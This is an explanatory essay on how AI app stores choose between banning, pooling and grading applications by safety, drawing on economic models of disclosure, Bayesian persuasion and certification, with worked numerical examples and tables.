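The ban would be a mistake if good sellers were scarce. With a tenth as many sellers in grade 4, banning grade 3 would raise the price of grade 4 to 74 cents, well above its monopoly price of 44 cents. Revenue would be $111, compared with $172 if the platform showed buyers both grades. To rule this out, Light and colleagues require that the grade with the highest price when listed alone have at least as much supply as demand at its monopoly price. Software usually meets this requirement more easily than cleaning does, because a developer can serve another thousand users without working a thousand more hours. The result also holds if sellers have spare capacity, but the method fails if demand exceeds supply and some buyers go without.

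When the theorem applies to this kind of market, the best single category is always one of the platform's own grades, not a merger of several. Adding grade 3 sellers to grade 4 lowers the quality buyers expect and increases the supply, and both push the price down. If better grades also sell at higher prices, the best policy is to list only the top grade.

App stores are closer to markets like Amazon, where sellers set their own prices. Sellers decide whether to join and then compete on price with everyone under the same label. Light and colleagues assume that better products cost more to supply. Buyers can't tell products with the same label apart, so they buy the cheapest, and the price falls to the lowest cost of any seller under that label. Sellers with higher costs leave.

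So a pool of several grades ends up containing only the lowest. Pooling grades 3 and 4 has the same result as listing grade 3 and banning grade 4, and pooling all four leaves only grade 1, the riskiest. This is Akerlof's market for lemons, except that the decline stops at the lowest grade instead of emptying the market. Pooling therefore can't earn the platform more than it could with a ban, however buyers' types are distributed.

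### When more than one category is best

Suppose instead that F(m)m is concave over the relevant types, meaning that the elasticity is −2 or lower throughout. If sellers set prices and every grade would attract some buyers, the platform earns the most by disclosing every grade it has and banning none. When the platform sets prices, Light and colleagues prove only that keeping all the grades earns at least as much as keeping just the best one, provided that F(m)m is concave over the relevant range and the best grade already sells at or above its monopoly price.

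They also show that the theorem needs all of its conditions. If F(m)m fails to be convex somewhere, two categories earn strictly more than one at some prices and qualities, and the same goes for three or more. If F(m)m is convex but one of the regularity conditions fails, several categories can again earn more than one. For example, the only available menu with one category might have a price so high that hardly anyone buys. A single category can still win when a condition fails. With an exponential distribution of rate 1 in the two-grade example, the elasticity passes −2 partway through the buyers of the lower grade, but the ban still earns a fraction of a cent more per potential buyer.

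Many familiar distributions are convex-concave, meaning that F(m)m is convex up to some type m* and concave above it. For an exponential distribution with rate λ, m* is 2/λ. When sellers set prices, the number of categories depends on where m* falls on the staircase. Steps that cost less than m* per unit of quality favour bans, and costlier steps favour disclosure.

Suppose that four grades have qualities 1, 2, 3 and 4 and cost developers $0.50, $1.50, $3 and $5 per sale, so that each successive unit of quality adds $0.50, $1, $1.50 and $2. With an exponential distribution of rate 1.6, m* is 1.25, which lies between the costs of the steps to grades 2 and 3. Light and colleagues' result then implies that the best menu has two or three categories, and in this example it has two.

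| Grades listed, each with its own label | Revenue per 1,000 potential buyers |
|---|---|
| 4 only | $677 |
| 3 and 4 | $687 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | $669 |
| All four | $644 |

This seems a more realistic guide for safety ratings than the single-category theorem, since probably fewer buyers would pay the highest prices for safety. The platform would ban apps with the lowest grades and publish the grades of the rest. But it would have to know its buyers well to choose how many grades to keep. Listing only grade 4 earns within 2 percent of the best policy, and would earn more than that policy if buyers' willingness to pay were distributed slightly differently.

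### Excluding too much, not hiding too much

Light and colleagues summarise their result as banning some sellers and not distinguishing between the rest, which resembles how the App Store works. That resemblance alone does not show that the theorem explains why commission-funded stores keep their findings private.

Where the theorem's conditions hold, the platform can earn the most by listing only one of its own grades, in both kinds of market. It tells buyers nothing about how the listed sellers differ because its own checks have found no difference. If Google gave one grade to a photo app that refuses every test prompt and another to an app that refuses nearly all of them, then under the model it would have a reason to remove one of the apps, but no reason to list both and hide the difference. A reason to hide known differences has to come from outside the model, such as from income that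 grows with use, which can favour a censorship policy.

In this model, the platform excludes too much. In the uniform example, 200 of the 600 people would have bought the lower grade at a price that covered its cost, but the platform removes it because half of them will pay more for something else. A platform could describe such a ban as a safety measure even if the banned applications were good enough for the people who wanted them.

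Whether the result applies to AI applications depends partly on what kind of danger the rating measures. In the model, quality is never below zero, and any buyer who cares about quality at all will buy a product of positive quality if the price is low enough. This fits an honest, carelessly built note-taking app but not the malicious math-calculator skill, which no informed user would install even for free. A platform has good reason to ban such a skill however elastic demand is.

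The model fits even less well when apps harm third parties. It assumes that buyers agree on which products are better and differ only in how much they will pay. But someone shopping for an undressing app would rank the apps that refuse such requests lowest, so a platform that banned the products these buyers considered worst would remove the safest ones.

Light and colleagues also assume that a better product costs more for every unit sold. That is true of some safety measures, such as a second model that checks each reply before the user sees it. But a developer pays for a security audit once, however many copies it sells. Suppose the safer application costs no more per sale than the riskier one, and competition brings both prices down to that cost. If the platform shows the grades, every buyer who values safety takes the safer application, and the riskier one loses its customers without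 a ban. The platform then earns the same whether it bans or discloses. The developer would still need another way to pay for the audit, because the price covers only the cost of each sale.

The model is also of little use for free applications. Many agent skills are free, so the platform earns no commission on them and can't use revenue to choose between banning and grading.

### Other models with different distortions

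Developers in an app store can usually charge more than their costs, because their products differ and users don't compare every one. Teh (2022), in *Platform Governance*, studied platforms where sellers keep this kind of markup. A platform that takes a fixed percentage of the price shares in the markup, so it may choose rules that weaken competition.

One such rule is a limit on the number of sellers. In a calculation with ten possible sellers and a fee of 20 percent, Teh found that the platform admits fewer sellers than would be best for buyers, sellers and itself together, as long as the sellers' cost per sale is low. Light and colleagues also find that the platform may exclude too much, but for a different reason. Teh's platform is protecting the markups of the sellers it admits, while sellers in the example above earn no markup.

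For quality standards, Teh reaches the opposite conclusion, that a platform taking a fixed percentage of sales may set its standard too low. Buyers in this part of the model inspect products one at a time, and each inspection takes effort. If the platform admits more bad products, finding a good one takes longer, so buyers settle sooner, sellers can charge more, and the platform earns more from each sale. Teh's example is Steam, a computer game store that takes 30 percent of sales and has reportedly been reluctant to adopt cheap measures that would raise the average quality of its games.

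Two things limit how far this applies to AI safety. First, the effect weakens as the cost of each sale rises, and a chatbot whose developer pays OpenAI or Google for every message costs much more to run than a finished game. Second, buyers in Teh's model learn whether a product is defective by inspecting it. Inspection doesn't reveal a hidden backdoor, so letting in more applications that have one wouldn't make anyone search for longer. The argument works better for faults that users can see, such as a chatbot that crashes. Teh also finds that the distortion disappears in this case if the platform can choose its percentage, because it can then raise its income directly.

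A seller may also offer few options because it is withholding information from buyers. *Screening with Persuasion* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2022) studies a seller that controls what buyers know about their own tastes as well as about the product. A store's recommendation system might do this if it can tell from someone's files how much that person would benefit from a more secure assistant. In the paper's model, even if tastes vary continuously, the seller offers a limited number of options and tells each buyer only which range their tastes fall into.

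A buyer who knows exactly how much they value quality can always choose a cheaper option, so the seller has to leave keen buyers some gain to stop them from doing so. The seller can reduce that gain by keeping buyers with similar tastes from learning about small differences in how much they value quality, and giving them the same product costs the seller very little. The number of options never exceeds the highest available quality divided by the lowest, so with qualities from 2 to 8 there would be at most four. *Learning to Price with Persuasion* (Balcan, Pagare and Singh, 2026) showed that a seller can find a nearly optimal scheme of this kind from a sample of buyers, without knowing the distribution of tastes in advance.

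Buyers under this scheme know less than the seller, as users of a pooled app store do. But these buyers don't know how much they need quality, while the app store's users don't know which of the listed apps are safe.

### What the model leaves out

Light and colleagues treat each seller's quality as fixed. In their model, a developer whose application falls just below the cutoff can't improve it and reapply, although developers rejected by Apple often do. They say that their general method could accommodate sellers who improve, but that the set of possible menus would be different and harder to work out. They also don't consider how the platform collects its grades or what it learns about sellers over time.

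The model also has no rival platform, so a buyer who doesn't like the menu buys nothing. In a real market, some of the 100 people whom the ban leaves with nothing might buy the cheaper application from another store. The first platform would lose nothing more on that sale, but it might lose those customers' later purchases. Light and colleagues call competition between platforms a topic for future work.

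Sellers are assumed to have no way to prove their own quality. Buyers learn about it only from the platform's labels, and a high price doesn't persuade them that a product is good. The conclusion that every careful developer leaves a pool depends on this assumption. If a developer could publish an outside security audit that buyers trusted, it might keep charging $4 while sharing a label with competitors that charge $1.50, and pooling would do less damage.

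Finally, buyers in the model compare all the labels and prices without effort. Light and colleagues expect that the best menu would change if searching took effort. They guess that a platform might then do better by publishing two categories, certified and uncertified, and banning everyone else. They haven't proved this, but they point out that some online marketplaces are already set up this way.

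## When the platform earns from use: why safe and risky applications may share one badge

Many AI applications are free to install, so a platform can't earn a commission on their price. It may still earn from their use, for example through advertising or subscriptions. A platform that earns this way wants as many installations as possible. It can often get more by giving safe and risky applications the same badge than by showing users each application's rating, even if users know exactly what the badge covers.

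### Persuading someone who knows the rule

The standard economic model of this situation is Bayesian persuasion. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version (*Bayesian Persuasion*, 2011), a sender chooses a rule for what to find out and report, announces it before seeing any results, and then has to follow it. The receiver knows the rule, works out what each report implies, and does whatever is best for herself.

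Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation she would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminated defendants are innocent, but she convicts them all because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

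The prosecutor can't change the average probability of guilt. If 60 defendants each have a 50 percent chance of being guilty and 40 have no chance, the average is still 30 percent. But he can choose how that probability is distributed among defendants, and he gets the most convictions by making incriminated defendants only as likely to be guilty as a conviction requires.

### One hundred free applications

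Suppose a platform lists 100 free applications, each found by a different user. Every application gives its user a benefit worth 1. Fifty are safe. Another 30 have a 2 percent chance of leaking data, which would do the user harm worth 100, so on average they are worth 1 − 2 = −1. The last 20 have a 5 percent chance of the same leak, so on average they are worth 1 − 5 = −4. Users install any application they expect to be worth at least zero.

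If the platform says nothing, users expect an average value of −0.6 per application and install nothing. If it discloses every rating, they install the 50 safe applications and gain 50 in total. If it puts one badge on the first two groups, the 80 applications with the badge are worth 50 − 30 = 20 in total, or 0.25 each on average, so users install all 80. The platform gets 30 more installations than under full disclosure, but users gain only 20 instead of 50.

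The platform can also give the badge to five of the worst applications, chosen at random. This lowers users' total gain by another 20, to zero. Users are then indifferent between installing and not installing, and if they still install, the platform gets 85 installations. A sixth bad application would make the average gain negative, and users would stop installing anything with the badge.

No other rule does better for the platform. The safe applications provide 50 units of goodwill, which can offset risky ones. Each risky application adds one installation, but one from the middle group uses up 1 unit and one from the worst group uses up 4, so the platform gives the badge to the middle group first. The best rule is therefore a censorship policy, which gives every application above a quality cutoff the same label and reveals the quality of each application below it. The badge covers 35 applications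 that a fully informed user would refuse.

The platform could also ban the 15 applications without a badge. In this example, its income would not change, because nobody installs them. It would then remove the worst applications and list the rest under one label, much as the large app stores do. Income from use therefore gives a platform a reason to hide differences it knows about, and that reason is absent from the model of Light and colleagues. Apple and Google also take commissions, though, so the resemblance does not show that this is why they list applications this way.

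The example also suggests that the applications likely to share a badge with safe ones are those in the middle, such as the face-swapping apps that refuse some attempts to make nudes but not others. The conflict is mostly over these. A calculator certain to cause its user a loss of 100 would be worth −99, and the 20 units left after the middle group would not offset even one of those, so a platform whose users understand the danger would keep it out.

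Hiding some details from one side of a market can leave both sides better off. *Cream Skimming and Information Design in Matching Markets* (Romanyuk and Smolin, 2018) explains why, using the example of Uber, which didn't show drivers a passenger's destination until after pickup. Drivers who see everything turn down poor trips to stay free for better ones, which leaves passengers stranded and makes drivers compete harder for the good trips. But someone who declines a risky chatbot doesn't take a place from anyone else, so this defence of coarse disclosure doesn't carry over well to software.

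### Trusting users and cautious users

In the example, all users have the same minimum standard. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) let the standard vary between users, as it would between a hospital and someone making birthday cards. The platform knows how the standards are distributed but not what each user's standard is.

They proved that if the distribution of standards has a single peak, a policy with a single cutoff is best for any mix of products. If the distribution has more than one peak, another policy does better for some mix of products. The platform gets the most installations by disclosing everything if stricter standards are always more common than looser ones, and by disclosing nothing if they are always less common.

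Kolotilin and colleagues also found that a platform reveals less as users become more willing to accept what it offers. Suppose users in the example become less demanding, so that every application is worth 0.2 more to them. The safe applications now provide 60 units of goodwill, and the middle group uses up 24. The remaining 36 are enough for nine of the worst applications instead of five. A store whose users have few alternatives can therefore use a less informative badge.

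### Users who don't always choose the better option

At 85 installations, the platform relies on users installing something that is worth exactly zero to them. Real users might be distracted, in a hurry or confused by the label. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, studied what the platform should do about this. In their model, a user who sees a label with an average value of v installs the application with probability

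1 / (1 + e^(−βv)),

where β measures how strongly the user responds to differences in value. At β = 0 the user might as well toss a coin, and as β grows the user comes closer to always choosing the better option. Whatever β is, as long as it is finite, an application worth zero has only a 50 percent chance.

They proved that a censorship policy is still best for every value of β, but that the badge should cover fewer applications, or at least no more, when β is lower. If a badge only just persuades a rational user to install an application, half of the other users won't install it. If the platform removes some of the riskier applications, fewer carry the badge, but users are more likely to install each one that does.

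The figures below come from their formula with β = 4, applied to the 100 applications. A user with this β installs a safe application 98 percent of the time if its rating is visible. The platform shows users the rating of every application without the badge.

| Applications with the badge | Installations, rational users | Users' gain, rational users | Installations, β = 4 | Users' gain, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
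| 50 safe | 50 | 50 | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| 50 safe, 22 middle | 72 | 28 | 59.6 | 23.0 |
| 50 safe, 30 middle | 80 | 20 | 58.5 | 14.6 |
| 50 safe, 30 middle, 5 worst | 85 | 0 | 42.5 | 0 |

With imperfect users, the badge that was best with rational users is the worst of the four for the platform. The platform's best choice is instead to cover 72 applications.

A platform usually won't know β, and it has to show everyone the same badge. Feng and colleagues therefore compared policies by the share they secure, in the worst case, of the payoff the platform would get if it knew β. The policy designed for perfectly rational users can secure as little as 50 percent. The best robust policy, which is also a censorship policy, always secures at least 89.96 percent.

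The 50 percent figure has a short proof. Applications with the rational users' badge are worth at least zero on average, so users install each of them at least half the time. No policy could get more than one installation from each of these applications. This policy and the best policy for imperfect users reveal the rest individually, so those applications bring in the same number of installations under both.

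The worst case for both policies is a market in which two thirds of the applications are worth 1 and one third are worth −2. Their average value is zero, so under the policy for rational users the platform puts the badge on everything, and imperfect users install half. If those users are nearly rational, leaving out a few bad applications would persuade almost all of them to install. The robust badge covers about 90 percent of the applications, so the platform loses about 10 percent of its installations if users turn out to be perfectly rational.

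Giving the badge to too many risky applications is riskier for the platform than giving it to too few, because rational users install none of the badged applications if the badge covers even slightly more risk than they will accept. A platform that is unsure about its users therefore has a reason to be more open about its ratings than one that assumes they are rational.

### What the narrower badge still hides

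This narrows the conflict between the platform and its users. In the table, moving from 85 applications to 72 raises imperfect users' gain from 0 to 23 and gives the platform 17 more installations. Feng and colleagues proved that users never lose from this kind of change, however rational they are.

But users would gain 48.6 if the badge covered only the safe applications. The platform would lose 10 installations that way, so its best badge still covers 22 applications that an informed user would refuse. In the two-thirds example, the robust badge covers about 70 percent of the bad applications. The platform leaves out the rest to make the badge more convincing, and it stops when leaving out another would lose more installations than it gained.

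The argument for a shared badge is stronger when all the applications under it are good. Feng and colleagues constructed a case in which imperfect users do slightly worse when they can tell two good options apart, because they become more likely to pass up the less impressive one. The loss is only about 0.1%. This case gives a platform some reason not to bother users with small differences between safe applications, but it doesn't justify giving unsafe ones the same badge.

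### Whether the platform is bound by its rule

All these results assume that the platform chooses its rule in advance and follows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a strong assumption but think it reasonable in some settings, such as a school with a coarse grading policy or an agency that chooses a procedure for rating hospitals. AI platforms also publish rules, but they can change them or make exceptions, as OpenAI seems to have done for the Coinbase plugin.

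If the platform could decide case by case whether to publish a rating, the shared badge might not last. Suppose it can hide ratings but not falsify them, and users' standards vary. It would publish the rating of its safest application, because more people would install that application than if its rating were hidden among the others. The applications with hidden ratings would then be less safe on average, so the platform would gain by publishing the next safest rating, and so on until it had published them all. Paul Milgrom described this unravelling in 1981, and Kolotilin and colleagues note that it would happen in their model without advance commitment. A platform that keeps hiding ratings must either be bound by a rule or have users who don't treat a hidden rating as a bad sign.

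A sender can persuade a receiver without making a binding promise. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes an equilibrium in which the sender runs the same test several times and shows only the most favourable result, and the receiver takes this selection into account. A platform with several malware scanners could similarly show only the most favourable scan.

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) asked what happens if outsiders can see how many of each label the sender gives out but not how it assigns them. They call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by reassigning the labels without changing those numbers. Their used-car dealer has the same numbers as the prosecutor, with 30 good cars in every 100 and a rule that passes 60. The dealer would rather keep the good cars, so he would gain by secretly failing all of them and passing 30 more bad ones instead. Buyers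 would still see 60 passes, but they can foresee the swap, so they ignore the label and buy nothing.

An AI platform that earns the same from every installation has no such temptation, because it would still get 85 installations if it moved the badge from a safe application to a risky one. Lin and Liu proved that every disclosure rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on quality, as long as the numbers are visible. This no longer holds if risky applications pay the platform more, for example because their developers buy more advertising. Both Apple and Google have run ads for undressing apps.

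A platform that gains nothing from swapping labels may still fail to assign them properly. The sender in this model learns quality for free, but a platform has to pay for reviewers and scans. It could save money by checking less while giving out the usual number of badges, and users who saw only the totals wouldn't notice.

### What users think the badge covers

Users in these models know which applications the badge covers and what those applications are worth on average. Even the imperfect users in Feng and colleagues' model interpret the label correctly and make mistakes only when they act on it. This knowledge protects users from a badge that would make them lose on average, because they can ignore it and install nothing. The worst badge in the example therefore leaves rational users with a gain of zero.

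That protection disappears if users take the badge to mean that an application is safe. The platform can then put it on all 100 applications and get 100 installations. Users lose 60 in total, whereas with no badge they would have installed nothing and lost nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender bound by a rule does at least as well as it would under any other form of communication with a rational receiver, so 85 installations is the maximum in this example if users are rational. The platform can exceed that maximum with a misunderstood badge because users' beliefs are wrong.

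Current badges give users little of the information they need. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's explanation of its "Verified" badge gives the share of badged applications that had serious faults. To work out how safe badged applications are on average, a user would need something like Liu and colleagues' survey of malicious skills, repeated for badged applications and extended to milder faults.

### What an incident costs the platform

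The analysis so far assumes that a platform benefits equally from an installation whether or not the application later leaks someone's data. Feng and colleagues leave for future work the case of a platform that also values its users' long-run satisfaction. Kolotilin and colleagues model a version of this case by letting the sender (here, the platform) give some weight to the receiver's (the user's) gain. They find that, under fairly general conditions, the sender reveals less as that weight falls. In the example with rational users, a platform that valued one unit of their gain at more than a quarter of an installation would deny the badge to all 20 of the worst applications. It would deny the badge to the middle group as well only if it valued that unit at more than a whole installation.

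Lost business can have the same effect on a platform that doesn't care about its users at all. Each of the worst applications brings one installation and has a 5 percent chance of a leak. If the platform lost more than 20 later installations after each leak, it would do better without these applications. For the middle group, where the chance is 2 percent, the threshold is 50. A platform that expected to lose 100 installations after each leak would give the badge only to safe applications.

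Those figures assume that people find out about every leak and blame the platform. If they did so for only one leak in ten, each such leak would have to lose the platform more than 200 later installations to give it reason to keep out the worst group, and more than 500 to give it reason to keep out the middle one. Many harms from AI applications are hard to notice. A user whose passwords are stolen may never connect the theft with a calculator installed months earlier. Crashes and wrong answers are easier to trace, so the fear of losing users probably gives the platform more reason to deny a badge to unreliable applications than to insecure ones.

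## How many tiers to publish: certification fees, voluntary review and percentile badges

In the models so far, the platform rates every application and developers pay nothing for the rating. Many certifiers instead require the developer to apply, pay a fee or fill in forms, and the developer may decide not to. Economists who study such certifiers disagree about how many tiers to publish, from a single badge to exact scores. They disagree mostly because their models differ in who pays for the rating, whether sellers can avoid it and who sets the price afterward.

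### When developers pay for the badge

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that can learn each seller's quality and chooses how much of it to reveal. The certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose applications come in four equally common grades, worth $0, $4, $8 and $12 to buyers. Each developer knows its own grade and has one copy to sell, which costs nothing to supply. Buyers see only an application's badge, if it has one, and pay what they expect the application to be worth. The certifier charges every applicant the same fee.

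If the platform publishes exact grades, it can charge $4 and sell badges to developers with the top three grades. It can also charge $6 and sell to those with the top two, since buyers would then pay $2 for an application without a badge. Either fee earns $12 from every four developers, and no other fee earns more.

Now suppose the certifier gives the top three grades the same badge. An application with the badge is worth $8 on average, and one without it is worth nothing, so a developer in any of the three grades will pay up to $8. The certifier earns $24, which is the full value of all four applications. Even the developer of the $12 application pays, because buyers would assume an application without the badge was the worst one. The AI equivalent would be a badge that means only "not malware", sold at the same price to careful and careless developers.

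The fee depends on what buyers think of applications without a badge. If no developer applied, buyers would pay the overall average of $6 for an unbadged application, and no developer would give up that $6 for a badge whose fee equals the revenue it brings in.

The certifier could also earn $24 by publishing exact grades and charging developers $4, $8 or $12 depending on the result. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, proved that a certifier can earn the same maximum profit with a flat fee as with fees that depend on the certificate, but that with a flat fee it must pool some grades to do so. Regulators have favoured flat fees since the financial crisis of 2007–09, because a credit rating agency that earns more from better ratings has a reason to inflate them. If a platform sold safety badges, a flat fee would likewise remove its reason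 to inflate ratings but give it a reason to make them vague.

Lizzeri's result also depends on developers knowing how safe their applications are. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) shows that a certifier in Lizzeri's setting would earn nothing from sellers who didn't know their own quality. Buyers can see who had a test, so they have no reason to think worse of a seller who skipped it. The certifier can earn money if buyers can't see who had a test and sellers may hide the result. Sellers then pay for the chance of a good score, and buyers assume that a seller without a score is probably hiding a bad one. The certifier makes a profit even though its information has no social value in the model, so a profitable market for AI safety badges wouldn't prove that the badges help anyone.

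Buyers who dislike risk can change the result too. Quesada and Peyrache (2003), in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, found that with such buyers a monopoly certifier fully discloses every quality above a threshold and nothing about the rest. This case may be closer to app safety, where at worst a user could lose all the money in their bank account.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer the developers of $12 applications a separate badge for $10, which would leave them $2 instead of nothing. The old badge would then cover only applications worth $4 and $8, so its value would fall to $6, and another rival could offer the $8 group a badge for $7. This could go on until every grade had its own badge. But *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) reports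 preliminary results suggesting that several competing certifiers may raise the cost of disclosure and reduce the amount of it.

### When silence counts as bad news

Developers could also prove to users directly how safe their applications are, for example by publishing an audit. Under certain conditions they would all do so voluntarily, through the same unravelling that can lead a platform to publish every rating. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom both described this unravelling in 1981.

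In the four-grade example, buyers pay $6 for any application before developers disclose their grades. The safest developers then prove that their applications are worth $12. The remaining applications are worth $4 on average, so developers whose applications are worth $8 gain by disclosing too. The applications still undisclosed are then worth $2 on average, so developers whose applications are worth $4 also disclose. Only developers with the lowest grade don't disclose, and buyers can infer that grade from the missing disclosure.

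According to Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024), this argument requires that sellers know their own quality and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers are sure sellers have the evidence. Buyers also have to notice when a seller is silent and draw the right conclusion.

The cost of proof can stop the process early. If it is $5, the safest developers still disclose, because the $7 they keep ($12 − $5) is more than the $6 they would get by staying silent. But the $8 developers would keep only $3, less than the $4 that buyers now pay for a silent developer's application, so they don't disclose. If buyers can't tell whether a developer has been audited, the effect is similar, because a developer with a bad audit can pass for one that was never audited.

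AI applications don't meet these conditions well. A developer may not know that it has left a database open, a proper audit costs money, and someone installing a calculator probably doesn't wonder why its page lists no audit. Voluntary disclosure by developers is therefore a weak substitute for publication by the platform, which has already done the checks and could display "no audit submitted" where users would see it.

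Forcing developers to publish their audits can backfire if the audits are optional. Haghpanah and colleagues describe a 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite about sellers who don't yet know their own quality. If these sellers are allowed to hide a bad score on a quality test, they all take the test and disclose their scores, but if they must publish every score, none of them takes it, because buyers then know that an untested seller isn't hiding a bad one. A platform that wants published audits would have to require developers to get audited.

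Companies may disclose more when readers only partly understand what they publish. In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, investors see an imprecise version of each company's report. This helps a company with mediocre news, since investors may mistake it for one of the better companies that also published. Full disclosure can then continue even if publishing has a small cost. The same mechanism may explain why many companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics call expensive and unreliable.

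DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose both the test and whether to disclose the result, simple pass/fail certificates would probably dominate the market. They also found that a planner could improve on this outcome by raising the standard for a pass.

### When mediocre developers can stay away

A certifier may have reason to publish coarse grades even if its only aim is to inform the public. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, studied such a certifier, for example a non-profit, when applying takes sellers time and trouble. With exact grades, buyers learn more about each seller who applies, but fewer sellers apply.

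In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose applying costs a developer the value of 0.4 units of quality. Under exact grading, a developer with quality 0.8 gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 by applying and the same by not applying, because unlabelled applications range in quality from 0 to 0.8 and buyers expect an average of 0.4. Only the top 20 percent therefore apply, and buyers learn very little about the other 80 percent.

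With a pass mark of 0.5 and no other grade, buyers expect a quality of 0.75 from an application that passed and 0.25 from one with no label. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost, so everyone who can pass applies. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider "honors" grading, which gives middling applicants a plain pass and the best applicants an exact score. With a pass mark of 0.4 and exact scores from 0.8 up, 60 percent apply.

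The table uses their formulas to compare the three schemes at this cost and at a lower one. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between an application's quality and the quality buyers expect. With no grading, it would be 0.29. At the lower cost, the honors scheme has a pass mark of 0.1 and gives exact scores from 0.2 up.

| Grading | Share who apply, cost 0.4 | Typical error, cost 0.4 | Share who apply, cost 0.1 | Typical error, cost 0.1 |
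|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20% | 0.21 | 80% | 0.026 |
| Pass/fail | 50% | 0.14 | 50% | 0.14 |
| Honors | 60% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.013 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that if applying costs anything, exact grading is never the most informative scheme, and the most informative one is always either pass/fail or honors grading. Pass/fail beats exact grading only if applying costs more than about 0.32, but honors grading beats it at any cost low enough that someone still applies. This is because adding a very narrow "pass" band just below the exact scores loses almost no information, since everyone in the band has nearly the same quality. The band also takes the best sellers out of the unlabelled group, so buyers know more about those who remain.

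More tiers can help if buyers already expect different things from different sellers. An unknown developer might find a "Silver" label worth applying for, but a famous bank would apply only for "Gold". Harbaugh and Rasmusen constructed a case in which several letter grades are the most informative scheme because buyers' expectations differ in this way.

They also looked at real environmental labels. Of 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, only 5 had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 of the mandatory labels they found did. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and they point out that governments may be more likely to require a label where quality is easy to measure.

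This argument is stronger for optional programs and for checks that need the developer's help. If Google published a score based on developers' records of the hostile prompts they had tried, some developers might try fewer. The argument doesn't justify hiding the results of the checks that Apple and Google already make, because an app can't get into their stores without review. Where review is mandatory, Harbaugh and Rasmusen expect coarser grades to leave buyers worse informed. Developers can still leave a platform, though, which is much easier for the maker of a connector than for the maker of an iPhone app.

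The model has limits even for voluntary review. Harbaugh and Rasmusen say that it isn't appropriate where a single fault is enough to fail a product, as in tests for hazardous chemicals. A backdoor is enough to fail an application. Their example also assumes that overestimating a product's quality is no worse than underestimating it by the same amount, but a user who overestimates an application's safety may lose much more than one who underestimates it.

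Asseyer and Weksler reach a similar conclusion for a regulator that designs the certificate but lets a profit-seeking certifier set the fee. If the certificate is very precise, the certifier charges so much that only some sellers buy it. The regulator can get more information to buyers by merging the lower results and revealing the higher ones exactly, because more sellers then take part. Asseyer and Weksler mention that only about half of US municipal bonds are sold with a credit rating, which has around twenty steps, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96 percent of the US dishwasher market. This is only loose support, because the two markets differ in many other ways.

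### When the developer sets the price after the rating

*Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure* (Agrawal, Feng and Tang, 2026) models a platform that rates every product, with no way to opt out. A single seller sees the published rating and then sets the price that earns it the most. Buyers' valuations rise linearly with quality. In this model, full disclosure always earns at least as much as any other policy.

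Suppose two applications, one perfectly safe and one completely unsafe, each have 1,000 potential users. Of these, 400 would pay $10 however unsafe the application is, and the other 600 would pay $10 if it were perfectly safe, $5 if it were halfway safe and nothing if it were completely unsafe. If the platform publishes the ratings, the safe application sells to all 1,000 people at $10 and the unsafe one sells to the 400 at $10, for a total of $14,000. If the platform hides the ratings, users expect both applications to be halfway safe, so each developer does best by charging $5 and selling to everyone, for a total of $10,000.

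Disclosure earns more because the developer can choose which customers to sell to based on the rating. For any fixed group of customers, revenue is linear in expected quality. At each quality level, the developer sells to the group that brings in the most revenue, so its revenue follows the highest of these lines, which is a convex curve. By Jensen's inequality, the average revenue from a good rating and a bad one is at least as high as the revenue from a rating halfway between.

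Light and colleagues also used Jensen's inequality, but they found that a ban often earns more. In their model, applications compete for the same buyers. In the earlier two-grade example, the ban earned more because 100 people who would have bought the $1.50 application bought the $4 one instead. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, people buy the one product or nothing, so removing it would only lose its sales. Competition also held the safer application's price at its cost of $4 in the two-grade example, whereas the monopoly seller in Agrawal and colleagues' model can charge more after a good rating.

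An app that takes medical dictation in Welsh may have no close substitute, so disclosure would probably earn the platform more than a ban. A basic photo editor has hundreds of competitors, so Light and colleagues' model is the better guide. The two models differ on whether to keep lower-graded apps on the list. Under either model, a platform that relies on commissions has little reason to list apps of different grades under one label.

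### How much revenue a few tiers secure

Exact ratings may be too detailed for a badge, so Agrawal and colleagues also asked how much revenue a platform would lose by publishing only a few tiers. They assume the platform has to choose its tiers without knowing what buyers want. They measure each set of tiers by the share of full-disclosure revenue the platform would still earn in the worst possible market.

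Percentile tiers do well by this measure. Each covers a fixed share of the catalogue, such as the top 10 percent, regardless of the quality of the applications in it.

| Number of percentile tiers | Share of the best revenue secured | Size of the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 77.18% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 85.54% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 89.46% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 91.71% | 9.0% |

The five tiers cover, from the bottom up, about 30, 25, 20, 15 and 9 percent of the catalogue. Five equal tiers would secure only 83 percent. If a tier runs from percentile a to percentile b, written as fractions, the best possible revenue can exceed what the tiers earn by a factor of at most

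1 + (b − a) / (1 + √(1 − b))²,

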